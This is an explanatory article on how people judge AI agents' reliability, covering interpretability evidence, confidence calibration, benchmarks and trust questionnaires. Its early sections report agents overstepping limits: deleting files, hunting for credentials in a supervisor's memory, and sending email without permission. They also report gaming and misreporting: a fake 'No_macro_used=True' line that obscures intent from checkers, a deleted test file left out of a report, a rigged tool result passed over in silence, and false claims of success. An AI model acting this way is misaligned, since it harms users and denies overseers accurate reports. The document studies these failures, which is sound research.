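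The best causal evidence concerns coding agents that took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked them to delete. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue them. Steering the model towards internal patterns associated with "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Patterns for frustration, or for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Anthropic derives the emotion patterns from stories about characters with those emotions, so the labels don't show that the model feels anything. In transcripts without steering, the positive patterns were also more active, on average, before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think. Someone with only the traces could have seen that the agent hadn't paused, but not what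 made a pause less likely. The result describes a tendency across many runs and can't fully explain any one deletion.

In another session, an agent reported that it lacked the credentials to sign a code change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The trace records each command, and active features for security risks and unsafe code suggest that the model represented these steps as risky.

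Anthropic then steered the unsafe-code feature. Suppressing it made the model stop searching for credentials and pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. The feature affected behaviour, but a reader could not have predicted both effects from its label. Anthropic speculates that the agent went ahead despite the risk because its drive to meet the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the danger.

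Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined two methods to explain a misreported tool result. They asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and secretly rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The trace shows the discrepancy but not whether the agent misread the result, corrected it or meant to deceive. The decoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A circuit graph supported this account, with features for "ends with 91" active across the original question. References to deception appeared only as Opus gave its answer, so the researchers think it registered the mismatch without having planned to deceive. The graph only estimates causes; changing the activations would establish them more firmly.

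Some of the most striking cases have no causal test. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and it added a line to its script, "No_macro_used=True", that did nothing. The trace shows that the line is false but not why the model added it. The decoder's descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In a second run, the model deleted a test file and left this out of its report. The decoder's descriptions mentioned grading on about a tenth of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic trusts the decoder here and suspects that the autoencoder had never learned such a feature. That may be right, but the prompt had mentioned rewards, so the decoder could have been picking up a theme from the text. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader influenced the model's output in either case.

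Internal evidence can also count in an agent's favour. One agent was told not to read certain records, but a search it wrote was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. The agent then wrote in its reasoning that the margin of error it reported should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which could be detected without special tools.

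### Can researchers read single neurons?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought they couldn't read a model's neurons directly. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the token's running list of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues set out the standard view that many neurons mix unrelated concepts because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

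Evidence against this view built up during 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main function, and about 7% had two related functions.

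Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow outwards from an original concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) described neurons in a related model and used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, so a description as loose as "American places" might pass the test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

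Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons can therefore fire on unrelated inputs, as earlier work observed, and still be interpretable.

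Critics doubt how far these results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within a model family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90% figure but has not yet published a result. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the findings would hold on unfamiliar patterns and malicious prompts. Agents encounter both, so this objection seems more important for explaining their behaviour.

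If the neuron view is right, an auditor could inspect an open model without first training an autoencoder, which might miss a concept such as grading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't make a whole run readable, because at 286,000 neurons per token, a run of 10,000 tokens would involve nearly three billion neuron activations.

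### Limits, and who can use these tools

All these methods need access to the model's activations, which only the developer can grant for a closed model. They also examine the model one call at a time, while an agent's memory and tools lie outside the model. If the travel company's software shortened the flight agent's notes and dropped the fee, the activations at the payment step would contain no information about the fee, and investigators would have to look for the cause in the software. If the fee was still in the notes, a decoder might help show whether the activations represented it.

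Decoders take too much compute to run on every activation, because they generate hundreds of tokens for each one. At 300 tokens per activation, covering every token of one of the 287,000-token GAIA traces would mean generating about 86 million tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which activations to decode, and a decoder trained on one layer can miss information that is visible at another.

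The results also need expert interpretation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Decoders are easier to read, and AI auditors can use them too. In one test, an auditor with a decoder found the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for one with only other tools.

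Anyone can try a decoder on several open models through the website Neuronpedia. It won't help a traveller whose booking agent runs on a closed model, because the site has no access to that model's activations. Users of closed models have only the internal evidence that developers publish in system cards and incident reports.

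## The agent's stated confidence and measured reliability

A traveller who can't look inside a closed model can still ask the agent how likely its work is to be right. Suppose the flight agent answers "90%". The figure is useful if the agent succeeds about nine times in ten when it gives that answer, and if it gives lower figures for work that is more likely to be wrong. Checking either condition takes a record of many runs, with the agent's stated confidence and the actual result of each.

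### Where confidence figures come from

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask for it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished, with the whole run in view and a list of things to consider, such as errors along the way. This takes one extra call to the model, which has to process the history again on a long task but still uses little compute compared with the run itself. The weakness is that the same model answers using the same notes, so an agent that has lost track of the 40-dollar fee will probably leave it out of its confidence as well.

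A language model also computes a probability for each token it writes, and reading these takes almost no extra computation. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities from every action in a run, whereas earlier methods typically used only those from the final action. The probabilities measure how strongly the model favoured its wording, not the chance that the booking is right. If its notes omit the fee, a model may still give a very high probability to paying as its next action. Many providers of closed models don't release these probabilities.

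Another way to estimate confidence is to repeat the run and count how often the results agree. If the agent chooses the same flight in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and an agent that charges cards can only repeat its work in a test copy of the booking system. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that it is hard to define when two actions are equivalent. Agreement can also mislead, since an agent that omits the fee in every run would score 100% despite the error.

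Finally, developers can train a separate predictor on past runs labelled as successes or failures. The predictor may take little compute to run, but someone has to collect and label the runs first, and a predictor fitted to one model may not suit the next version. Rabanser and colleagues consider every method except asking the agent for its confidence impractical for typical users of the leading models, so their results concern stated confidence.

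### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and succeeds on 35 of them. It states 60% confidence on another 50 tasks and succeeds on 30. Its overall success rate is 65%.

Expected calibration error sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

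Here n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. The gap is 0.20 in the 90% group, where the agent succeeded 70% of the time, and zero in the 60% group. Each group has half the tasks, so the calibration error is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better.

| Stated confidence | Result | Tasks | Squared error per task | Total |
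|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Success | 35 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 90% | Failure | 15 | 0.81 | 12.15 |
| 60% | Success | 30 | 0.16 | 4.80 |
| 60% | Failure | 20 | 0.36 | 7.20 |

The squared errors total 24.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.245 over 100 tasks. An agent that stated 65% every time would score 0.2275, and lower scores are better. A user who already knew the overall success rate would therefore have done better to ignore this agent's stated confidence.

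Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The example has 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 700 pairs, the failure does in 450, and 1,125 are ties, so AUROC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.55.

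If the agent states 70% wherever it used to state 90%, its calibration error falls to zero, but its Brier score only improves to 0.225, and its AUROC doesn't change because the order of the tasks is the same. The agent is now perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence still gives a user little help in deciding which work to check. Overconfidence is easier to correct for when the agent ranks its work well. A travel company with such an agent can look up how often its bookings have been right when it stated 90% and use that number instead.

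### From single steps to whole runs

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 50 steps, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't. An agent that leaves out a fee carries the mistake into every later step, and a booking with confusing records is hard at every step. Both make errors cluster in the same runs. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, anywhere from 50% to 99% of runs could be free of errors. The low figure applies if no run has more than one error, and the high figure if the same 1% of runs go wrong at every step. So calibrated confidence at each step doesn't give calibrated confidence for the whole run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains.

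The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the run. If the agent notices and repairs four errors out of five, lasting errors fall to 0.2% per step and the success rate over 50 independent steps rises to about 90%. Agents do recover in practice. In the airline runs that Chaduvula and colleagues studied, incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Some of the successful simulated-robot runs in *From Language to Action* (2026) also required the agent to recover from a problem.

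One way to estimate an agent's confidence in a whole run is to combine its confidence at each step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three rules, which take the last figure, the average or the lowest. If the flight agent were 95%, 60% and 95% confident at its three actions, the rules would give 95%, 83% and 60%. Using the lowest figure makes sense when a single bad step can make the whole run fail. In one test of a standard agent, it had the smallest calibration error, at 0.255, compared with 0.286 for the average and 0.306 for the last figure. All three errors are high, and no rule can help if the agent was confident at the step where it went wrong.

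### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that a success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They measure four dimensions of reliability with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task several times | Whether the result was the same, whether the agent used the same mix of actions, whether it used them in the same order, and how steady its costs were |
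| Robustness | Injected tool faults, changed data formats or reworded the request | Success rate under each change divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Asked for the agent's confidence after the run | 1 minus calibration error, AUROC, and 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules in the traces | Share of runs with no violation, and how mild the violations were |

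The score for consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails consistently can therefore score high. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, with a success rate of 13%, tied for the highest score.

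The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability counts only the Brier-based score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That may have been the right choice, since GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its customer-service runs, and the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

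The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline requests from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. The team excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score from 0.56 to 0.77, since an agent looks overconfident when errors in the answer key cause its correct answers to be marked wrong. The team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers, for instance in copies online, and blocked the routes it identified.

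Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while success rates have climbed. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' success rates range from 17% to 80%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from how the reliability score is calculated. The average has little room to rise because every agent's robustness was already at least 0.84, and an agent that nearly always fails gets credit for consistency. Predictability alone varies more than the overall score, from 0.43 to 0.84.

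The high robustness scores may also be weak evidence that agents can recover from broken tools. The researchers set a fifth of tool calls to fail, for example by timing out. In their pseudocode, however, the test software then retries the call up to three times on the agent's behalf, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran that way, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls returned a fault to the agent. Scores varied more between models when requests were reworded in the casual style of a real user, with typos and abbreviations, ranging from 0.66 to 1 on GAIA.

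### How good the agents' confidence was

The study's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has separate pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks, Google's models and GAIA. The table below gives their calibration and Brier scores converted back into errors, so lower is better in those columns. The last column is the Brier score for always using the agent's overall success rate p as the confidence, which is p(1 − p).

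| Agent | Benchmark | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for quoting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 21% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 63% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 47% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
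| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Only GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a baseline that always quoted the model's success rate, and on τ-bench its advantage was tiny (0.156 against 0.163).

Calibration error has fallen a great deal, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods have become better at tempering overconfidence. But on τ-bench, the error may have fallen because agents succeeded more often rather than because they became less confident. If these agents were consistently overconfident, as the study found for τ-bench, their average stated confidence must have been about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5.

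Gemini 3.5 Flash is a more extreme case, with a calibration error and Brier score on GAIA almost exactly what an agent would get by stating 100% confidence every time. It is much better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its stated confidence is much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Some agents have become more careful. The best calibration error on GAIA was 0.03, and Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated there. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, though, for most models, accepting only the runs with the highest stated confidence would have been no better than accepting runs at random.

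The τ-bench numbers come from a small sample. The paper describes five runs per task, but the dashboard's figures for GPT-5.5 fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, with 62 successes and 16 failures. An AUROC based on 16 failures could easily be off by 0.1.

### Predicting success before, during and after a run

A confidence figure would be most useful before the agent starts, when the user can still choose to do the job by hand. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success before starting and again as they worked. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as a multi-step task went on. Reasoning models were no better than others, and sometimes worse. After failing, only some models lowered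 their estimates and made better choices about which tasks to attempt.

Even after finishing a task, an agent may wrongly report that it succeeded. In *From Language to Action*, every model that controlled the simulated robots except Claude reported success in some trials it had failed. Claude didn't fail any trials, so the results don't show whether it would have recognized a failure. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial.

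*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a software task and no information from the run. It reaches an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, which is within the range of systems that monitor the agent's run. A system can therefore score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is enough for deciding whether to delegate a job or which model to use, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to halt a run in progress.

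*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests whether an agent's confidence predicts which tasks it will fail and, separately, which attempts at the same task will fail. It studies two agents built on a small open model, which carried out household tasks in a text-based game. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail with an AUROC of about 0.83. For attempts at the same task, AUROC fell to 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other. Over all steps, it was about 0.65 for both, but counting the steps gave 0.75 and 0.68, because failed attempts tend to take longer. Anyone selling a failure detector should therefore have to show that it outperforms a step count. The comparison within tasks depends on only about 20 tasks per agent, those with both successes and failures, and larger models may do better.

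Stated confidence is hard to interpret partly because an agent's plan changes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that agents on long research tasks often switch from one line of search to another, so their early confidence is about an approach they may drop. Stated confidence becomes much more informative after the last switch. An operator watching a live run can't know which switch will be the last, so this finding is more useful for deciding whether to accept finished work than for stopping a run early.

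### What a benchmark score means for the next task

Two agents with the same 80% success rate can behave very differently. One always succeeds on four fifths of its tasks and never on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The second agent has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding on all five of five attempts at a task, but it almost always succeeds at least once. A travel company could learn which requests the first agent can't handle and send those to staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

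Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, a 2025 model, was tested on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A score also depends on the setup as well as the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, Princeton's leaderboard page for *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 78% when the model runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. A second page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists 42% and 33% for the same model in two other setups. A user whose agent runs in a fourth setup can't tell which figure applies.

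### What a time horizon means

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need, not the time the agent takes. METR runs each agent on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve that relates success to length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a ten-hour horizon is therefore predicted to fail half of ten-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can do ten hours' work reliably.

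Reliable work starts at much shorter lengths. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% ones. A ten-hour horizon would then mean 80% success on two-hour tasks. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so one can extend it:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task length and h the 50% horizon. A five-fold gap between the two horizons makes β about 0.86, and the success rate then reaches 98% only for tasks of about six and a half minutes. In a January note, METR (2026) observed that some tasks aren't worth automating below that level, namely those where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect.

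The figure of six and a half minutes is illustrative and probably too pessimistic. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In March, METR (2026) estimated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. At those limits, the ten-hour 50% horizon would fall to six and a half hours and the two-hour 80% horizon would rise to four.

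METR's time horizons depend on the tasks used to measure them. These tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Its human completion times come from skilled people new to the project, so someone who knows the work well may finish a "two-hour" task much faster.

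A time horizon can help a travel company decide which agents to try, but the company can only learn whether one is reliable enough to charge cards unsupervised by testing it on its own bookings. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, the company would need to check about 149 typical bookings and find no failures, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. It would have to repeat the check whenever the provider changed the model.

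## Measuring trust with questionnaires

A travel company that has checked 149 bookings knows something about how trustworthy its agent is, but it can only guess what customers believe about the agent unless it asks them. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. A typical trust scale is a list of statements about a system, each of which people rate with a number. The score is the average rating, so misreading one statement has less effect on it.

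### The theories behind the scales

Much of the theory comes from a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman of trust between people in organisations. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) summarises it as a model in which trust depends on how people judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. For the flight agent, ability covers finding the Thursday flight and adding up the charges. Integrity covers keeping to the traveller's limit and doing nothing the traveller didn't agree to. Benevolence is harder to apply because it isn't clear that software means anybody well. A traveller might instead ask whether the company built the agent to find cheap changes or to sell expensive ones, which Lee and See call the agent's purpose.

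Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, situational trust depends on circumstances such as the risk and the time available, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. A traveller might give a booking agent a high score because they like gadgets, are changing a cheap flight and have had four good bookings, but only the bookings are evidence about the agent. A company that wants to know what customers have learned should therefore question the same people before and after using the agent. Even then, errors lower learned trust only if people notice them, so someone who never looks at the 125-dollar charge has no reason to lower their score.

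### Scoring the trust-in-automation scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale, which measures trust in automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, for example that the system deceives, that the person is wary of it, or that its actions will do harm. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable, that it has integrity, or that the person is confident in it.

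Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of research scales found that the original paper on the scale met 6 of 13 guidelines for scale development. Jian and colleagues had tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and they published no test of the scale's reliability or validity.

They also found that trust and distrust were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that they were opposite ends of one dimension. If so, a researcher can reverse the ratings on the negative items (x becomes 8 − x) and average all twelve ratings into a single score. Two invented travellers illustrate the problem with a single score.

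| Traveller | Average of the 7 trust ratings | Average of the 5 distrust ratings | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the agent | 2 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Has used it often, and once paid a surprise fee | 4 | 4.8 | 3.67 |

A company that saw only the single score would treat the two travellers alike, even though the first has no opinion yet and the second has good reasons both to trust the agent and to distrust it.

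Scharowski and colleagues tested the single-score view in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and a plan published in advance. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. Two underlying attitudes explained the ratings better than one. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and the researchers wanted at least 0.95, two attitudes scored 0.952 and one scored 0.887. They advise researchers to average the trust and distrust statements separately and never combine them.

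That is sensible advice, though the evidence for two attitudes isn't conclusive. Scharowski and colleagues wanted a score below 0.06 on another index, but the two-attitude version still scored 0.103. People may also respond differently to negative wording whatever it is about, which would split the statements in the same way. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and base part of their argument on theory.

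### Reliability and validity

Reliability here usually means internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different statements agree. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, which treats all the statements as varying equally, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Scharowski and colleagues report 0.94 for the seven trust statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.69, and 0.88 for the five distrust statements. Both are high. But alpha would also be high if all the statements measured enthusiasm for technology, so researchers need separate evidence of validity, that is, of whether the scale measures trust at all.

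One such test is whether scores change when the system gets better or worse. For the chatbot, average trust was 4.57 after the good video and 2.00 after the bad one, while distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. But these failures were gross, since the bad chatbot stated that 50 is a bigger number than 5,000 and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A scale that detects such failures might still miss the difference between an agent that gets 95% of bookings right and one that gets 85%.

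McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, varied the ability and integrity of AI applications in separate studies of 270 people each. Participants read a short description of an application and filled in the Jian scale. Trust was much lower when the application performed badly, and also when it acted without integrity. The integrity study included a flight-booking app, so the scale can register a lack of integrity in an application close to the running example.

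Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the application. In the integrity study, age, education, gender, general propensity to trust and which description people had read together explained 30% to 55% of the variation in intentions. Adding trust scores raised this to more than 70%. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues say that testing the scores against actual behaviour would be valuable.

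The scale also has a short form with three statements, about confidence, reliability and trust, so that researchers can ask repeatedly without much interruption. The short form has an alpha of 0.97, which implies that people treat the three as almost the same question. None of the statements is about integrity. Scores still fell when the system lacked integrity, but an operator who saw the fall couldn't tell whether customers thought the agent was incompetent or had overstepped.

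### A scale made for AI

Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer aimed to separate such reasons in *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* (2025). They drew 57 statements from theory and older scales, reduced them to 30 using answers from 883 people, and tested those 30 on another 1,204 people. The statements cover ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and overall trust. In their statistical model, each answer reflects both the person's overall trust and their opinion on one of the narrower subjects. Older scales correlated with overall trust but less with the narrower opinions, especially those about vigilance.

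For an agent, separate scores for ability and integrity ought to be worth the extra questions, but the scale's questions are still about AI systems in general. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, argue that trust depends on the use, so a scale for medical advice needs different questions from one for cars. They doubt that someone reading AI health advice can meaningfully rate Jian's statement that the system is "underhanded". They also repeat a criticism that most scales measure how trustworthy a system seems, although people may follow the advice of a system they think poorly of.

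### Competent work without permission

Integrity matters more when a system acts than when it only gives advice. Suppose the flight agent had found a flight within budget, noticed that the traveller's hotel dates no longer matched, and changed the hotel booking too. Even if the new dates were right, the traveller might object that they hadn't asked for the change.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen studied this sort of objection. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including these three.

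| Task | How successful was it? | Trust | Should the agent ask before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first, though most rated the text as adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. Fewer students reacted this way in the planning task, where eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

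High stakes alone didn't produce the reaction. The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before handing anything in. It is too late to check an email that has already reached a professor. The two tasks also differ in several other ways, and the researchers say they can't isolate which difference mattered.

The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the drop in trust may have come from students thinking the agent had done worse, rather than from its sending the email without asking. The task was to draft and send the email, so the agent arguably had permission to send it. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Students might not have complained if the agent had shown them a preview first. The sample was also small,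 and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

Asking students directly about permission was fairly clearly more revealing than asking about trust. Between the submission check and the email, average trust fell by 0.7 points, while the wish to be asked first rose by 2.25. The answers given at the end are also consistent with the argument for scoring trust and distrust separately. Of the 20 students, 14 rated the agent as more capable than ordinary chatbots and 18 rated it as riskier, so at least 12 thought both.

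### Trust in a skin-lesion classifier

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people's ratings follow a system's actual performance. Their system was an image classifier, not an agent, and only scored photographs of skin lesions for the likelihood of melanoma. In a preregistered study, 418 people in the UK each saw 15 cases with the melanoma score, a figure for how reliable the prediction was, and a heat map. For each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. They also filled in the Trust in AI Scale before and after.

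Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples. Another saw one confident and one unconfident prediction and was warned once, at the start, that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result a great deal. Only these two groups differed consistently, and only in their ratings of individual cases. Their trust was calibrated differently on three of six indicators of the classifier's performance. On the Trust in AI Scale, the differences disappeared once the analysis controlled for people's general propensity to trust and similar factors.

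Ventura and colleagues count this as partial support for disclosing limits, but the support is weak. People who received the warning trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples (about 73 versus 67), although a warning might be expected to lower trust. Another group saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and its trust didn't differ significantly from the warned group's, so the examples may have raised trust as much as the disclosure did.

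Brief experience didn't visibly help either, but participants never learned the correct diagnoses, and the researchers couldn't reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case. The study therefore leaves open whether people would improve if they found out when the system had been wrong.

Which set of 15 cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, but only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Much of the difference in calibration could come from how it is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would look well calibrated on a set where the classifier was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it was right half the time.

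People hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy when rating them, which is the finding that matters most for questionnaires. Trust correlated at 0.93 with trustworthiness and 0.87 with estimated accuracy. Researchers carefully distinguish these ideas, but a customer who moves a slider marked "trust" may simply be guessing how often the system is right.

### When people say one thing and do another

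Many researchers object to trust scales because what people say about a system can differ from what they do with it. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. Social barriers kept them from going to the experts, and a better opinion of either source wouldn't remove those barriers.

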